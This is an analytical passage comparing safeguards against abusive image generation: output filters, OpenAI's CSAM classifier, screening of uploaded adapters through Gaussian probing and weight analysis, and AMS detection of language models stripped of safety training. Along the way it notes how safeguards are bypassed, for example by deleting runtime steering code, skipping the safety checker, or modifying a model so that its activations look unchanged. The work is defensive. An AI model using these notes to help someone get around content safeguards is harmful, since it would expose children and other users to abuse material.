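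Adding toxic training data to make steering easier is a poor plan for an open-weight release if the steering is applied at runtime. Anyone who deletes the steering code gets a model with a toxicity score of 49.5, worse than the 41.4 of the model trained on clean data. Changing the weights avoids this problem. Li, Chen and colleagues used preference training, which adjusts the weights towards answers that people or other models rate more highly, and got a toxicity score of 27.5 with 10% toxic data and 38.9 with clean data. They did not test whether this advantage remains after further fine-tuning.

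## Comparison with filtering outputs and screening models at the host

Training-data filters and activation edits both change what a model draws. An output filter checks the finished picture without changing the model. Hosting platforms, the sites where people share models, can examine each upload and refuse to distribute models adapted for abuse.

### Output filters at a company that runs the model

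An output filter scores each generated picture, as NudeNet does when researchers use it to measure edits, and withholds those that score above the operator's threshold. A lower threshold catches more violating pictures but also withholds more harmless ones. An operator who finds a gap in the filter can change the threshold or the classifier for every customer the same day, without changing the generator.

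OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the filters around a commercial image generator. A text classifier checks each request before generation starts. Another model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, checks the text and pictures that go into the generator and the picture that comes out. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce pictures that violate its policies. An automated grader then labeled each picture as violating or not, based on a consensus of ten judgments.

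| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that either check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed pictures, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In thinking mode, the model has learned to turn a hostile request into a harmless one. It generated far fewer violating pictures, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, so the violation rates after filtering were almost the same. Something similar could happen when a service combines an activation edit with a filter. The pictures that get past the edit may be borderline ones that are also hard for the filter to classify, so the service has to test the two together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

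These results depend on the grader. If it misses the same violations as the filter, the results undercount them. The table also doesn't show how many harmless pictures the filters withheld.

A company that runs the model can also act against the person who made the request, which it can't do when that person runs a private copy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find abuse material with a warning, and OpenAI pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

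#### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion came with an output filter called the safety checker. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the filter's parent model and identifying images that are not safe for work as its use. A filter built on CLIP can turn an image into a vector and measure its similarity to stored vectors for unwanted concepts, which takes much less time than generating the image. The model card's entries for the developer, languages and licence all read "More information needed".

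A checker that examines finished images suits a company that runs Stable Diffusion on its own servers. Someone who downloads the model can skip the checker, just as they can skip a runtime edit, because the image already exists on their computer before the checker examines it.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

The long-established way to detect CSAM is hash matching, which compares a picture with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It cannot detect new pictures, whether taken with a camera or generated by a model. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a new picture is CSAM and separately flags whether it may be AI-generated.

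Most developers could not build such a tool because they cannot lawfully hold the training data. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that this partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

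OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded pictures. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$ times as likely to be correct, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flag is about twice as likely to be right.

If the new tool's 52 flags contain all the abusive pictures that the old tool's 100 flags did, at least 48 of the old tool's flags were wrong. But the relative figures would be the same whether precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 5% to about 10% or from 45% to about 87%. To work out how many reviewers to hire, a service would need the absolute figure for its own traffic.

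Three companies that tried the classifier early measured different things, as Newsroom America reports:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

The 72% describes only flags with high scores, so precision over all flags may be lower. Invideo AI's figure does not measure precision, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone over a correct flag. SafetyKit's figure measures how much the classifier finds, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

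OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The most worrying result is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive pictures tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other suppliers publish no such figures, so nobody can tell whether those suppliers' classifiers do better. ROOST adds that performance is also weaker on the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

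Access is free, but an organisation has to apply and must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI provides the classifier through its own servers, so the maker of an open image model can't include it in a download. A private user would be unlikely to qualify for access. Restricting access is sensible, because an offender with unrestricted access could test pictures until one passed.

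### Why most flags can be wrong

A filter with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if violating pictures are rare. Suppose one picture in 10,000 violates the rules, and a filter catches 95% of violating pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pictures, it would catch 95 of the 100 violating ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

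In general, if $\pi$ is the share of violating pictures, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to the same filter and a million pictures each time.

| Violating pictures | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
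| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |

A developer who tests the filter on a collection in which half the pictures are violating would measure a precision of 99%. On a service where violations are rare, its precision would be below 1%. OpenAI's model card warns that precision on test data can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. An obvious reason is that the share of violating pictures differs between the two.

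At ten seconds per flag, human reviewers would need about 28 hours to check the 10,094 flags in the rarest case. Raising the threshold reduces the work but misses more violations. A second check also helps. If it had the same error rates as the filter and its errors were independent, it would leave about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on similar pictures, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

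### An activation edit raises no flags

An activation edit has false alarms too. When it reacts to a harmless prompt, the user gets a slightly altered or spoiled picture instead of a refusal, no reviewer has to look at anything, and nobody wrongly loses an account. This is an advantage for a category such as one artist's style, where a service has nothing to report to anyone.

When a person asks for abuse material and receives a harmless picture, the edit alone leaves no record, which is a drawback for serious crimes. The service cannot find or report other attempts by the same person, and it doesn't learn which prompts got past the edit. A conditional edit such as SHIFT already computes a probability that the concept is present, and a hosted service could log that probability. The edit would then also be a detector, with the same base-rate problem as any other.

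Using an edit with an output filter reduces the number of violating pictures that reach users, but a smaller share of the filter's flags are correct. If the edit stops 90 of the 100 violating pictures in the example, the filter catches 9.5 of the remaining 10 on average and misses 0.5, down from 5 without the edit. The filter still raises about 10,000 false flags, so its precision falls from 0.9% to below 0.1%. A service that depends on flags to find offenders should also check the prompts, which the edit does not change.

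### Gaussian probing

A hosting platform holds the model files but usually doesn't see the pictures people make after downloading them. Many of these files are adapters, small sets of LoRA matrices that specialize a base model, and offenders train and exchange adapters for making CSAM. Testing for this capability in the usual way, by prompting the model and examining the result, would be a crime.

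Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a test called Gaussian probing that produces no pictures. The team came from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, and the method works as follows:

1. The program loads the adapter into its base model and supplies random noise, without a request for any content.
2. It runs the denoising steps and records activations at chosen layers, but never decodes a picture.
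3. It averages the activations over all the steps and several samples of noise. With $m$ samples $\nu_j$ and $T$ steps, the result for an adapter $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta; \nu_j)$$

where $H^{(t)}$ is the activation at step $t$.

4. A linear classifier, trained on adapters of known type, sorts the result into safe content, adult content or CSAM.

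Gaussian probing relies on an idea similar to the one behind steering vectors. Training on a subject shifts the model's activations in a consistent direction, even when no prompt asks for that subject. Gaussian probing uses this shift to infer what the adapter learned, whereas an activation edit subtracts such a shift.

The researchers compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that reads the adapter's weights. In separating adult from safe content on about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, the weight classifier had an AUROC of 0.920 and Gaussian probing 0.924. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random adult adapter above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the weight classifier partly relied on the size of the weights, because people who make adult adapters tend to train larger ones. When the researchers removed the differences in size, the weight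 classifier's score fell to 0.832 and Gaussian probing's rose to 0.943.

For the main test, authorised organisations gave the team access to adapters known to specialise in CSAM, without the team holding any of them. Gaussian probing identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly classed under 1% of safe adapters as CSAM on the two older models and 4.2% on FLUX.1-dev, where security limits allowed only 4 noise samples instead of 512. It also classed about 2% to 4% of adult adapters as CSAM, and the researchers suspect that some of these were trained on abuse material.

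In *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe describes this result as 100 percent accuracy. The figure covers only the CSAM adapters and leaves out false alarms. The samples are also small. With no misses among 18 adapters, the true miss rate could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The limits for 34 and 74 adapters are 8% and 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

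Screening at the host also has a base-rate problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 new adapters specialize in CSAM. At a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, the platform would get about 4,200 false flags and at most 100 correct ones. At 1%, it would get about 1,000 false flags. A reviewer cannot check a flagged adapter by generating a picture, so the platform would have to hold the file back and examine its description, sample pictures and uploader. Screening is still useful because it narrows 100,000 files to a few thousand before anyone can download them.

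The method detects only adapters trained directly on the unwanted material. The researchers have not shown that it works on complete base models, and they do not address abilities that arise when users combine or merge adapters.

Civitai also uses a form of concept erasure to block CSAM in its own online generator, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. This has no effect on the adapters that people download, and the site still depends on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful ones.

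### Reading the adapter's weights

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tested a less compute-intensive method at the UK AI Security Institute. It never runs the model, so it needs neither noise samples nor a graphics card. They first surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform and found detailed training records in only 21% of them. Uploaders also write their own descriptions, so a platform cannot rely on the records or the descriptions.

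The method treats an adapter's change to a weight matrix as roughly

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{T}$$

where $a$ is the cue in the input that triggers the change, $w$ is the direction the adapter adds to the output and $\gamma$ is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers $w$ up to its sign. For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = 5$, then

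$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the leading direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Doubling every entry leaves that direction unchanged, so the method avoids the weakness that size caused in the simpler weight classifier.

Africa and colleagues used no CSAM adapters; they trained adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children and tried to tell the three groups apart. Their method scored 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing did slightly better, scoring 0.986 compared with 0.976, and combining the two methods gave 0.993 to 0.995. The age detector made no confident identification on any of 627 adapters with unrelated subjects.

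The researchers also hid the age training inside adapters built to look harmless in ordinary use. The score fell to 0.83 overall but remained 0.96 for children. Chance on this measure is 0.5, not the 0.33 given in the paper, so the overall result is good but not spectacular. The larger uncertainty is whether a detector for children's ages would recognize an adapter that combines children with sexual content. The evidence for Gaussian probing is stronger on this point because its developers tested it on the real category.

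### Language models with altered safety training

Hosts of language models face a related problem, since people upload versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), on Google's research site, introduces AMS, a scanner that measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless content, in units of their spread ($\sigma$). Safety training tends to separate the two groups, and some ways of undoing it bring them closer again. AMS also checks whether the direction associated with refusal has rotated.

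The test covered 14 versions of models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, some with safety training intact and others without it. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), but with so few models, the true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. The measurements are also noisy, with confidence intervals that had a median width of 3.4σ, while the published separations range from about 0.5σ to 5.5σ.

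Separation also predicts behaviour only loosely. Its correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests was −0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. One modified model had a separation of 5.45σ and an unchanged refusal direction, yet complied with 97% of the test requests. A host cannot detect this type of modification from activations alone, so it would also have to ask the model questions and grade the answers. Such testing is usually lawful, unlike testing for CSAM.

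Many uploaders openly advertise that their models have no safeguards, so a platform that wants to remove these models often doesn't need a scanner to find them. AMS would help most with models presented as safe, for instance to a business looking for a customer-service assistant. At its current accuracy, it is more useful for choosing which models to test further than for deciding which to remove.

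### Which safeguard serves whom

| Who acts | What they can add | Who is affected | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Filtered training data, a folded or trained edit | Everyone who uses the released weights | Hostile inputs and fine-tuning |
| Hosting platform | Screening and removal of uploads | People who download from that platform | Missed files and private exchange |
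| Service built on the model | Prompt and output filters, runtime edits, human review, account bans | The service's customers | Content that every check misses |
| Private user | Any filter or edit they choose to keep | That user | Whatever the user wants to make |

Only the model's maker can put a safeguard in every downloaded copy, which is the main argument for editing the weights even though a determined user can undo the edit.

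A service built on the model is in the best position to use output filters, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free general moderation model that gives text and images a score for each category. For CSAM, ROOST offers free software called Coop that connects OpenAI's classifier to a review queue and to NCMEC's reporting system. Editing the underlying model still helps such a service, because it reduces the number of violating pictures that the filters and reviewers have to handle.

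An edited model works without any setup for a private user who doesn't want to see nudity or gore. The host can only make it harder for a private user who wants to make CSAM to find a ready-made adapter. If that person trains an adapter at home on the base model, no platform can screen it.
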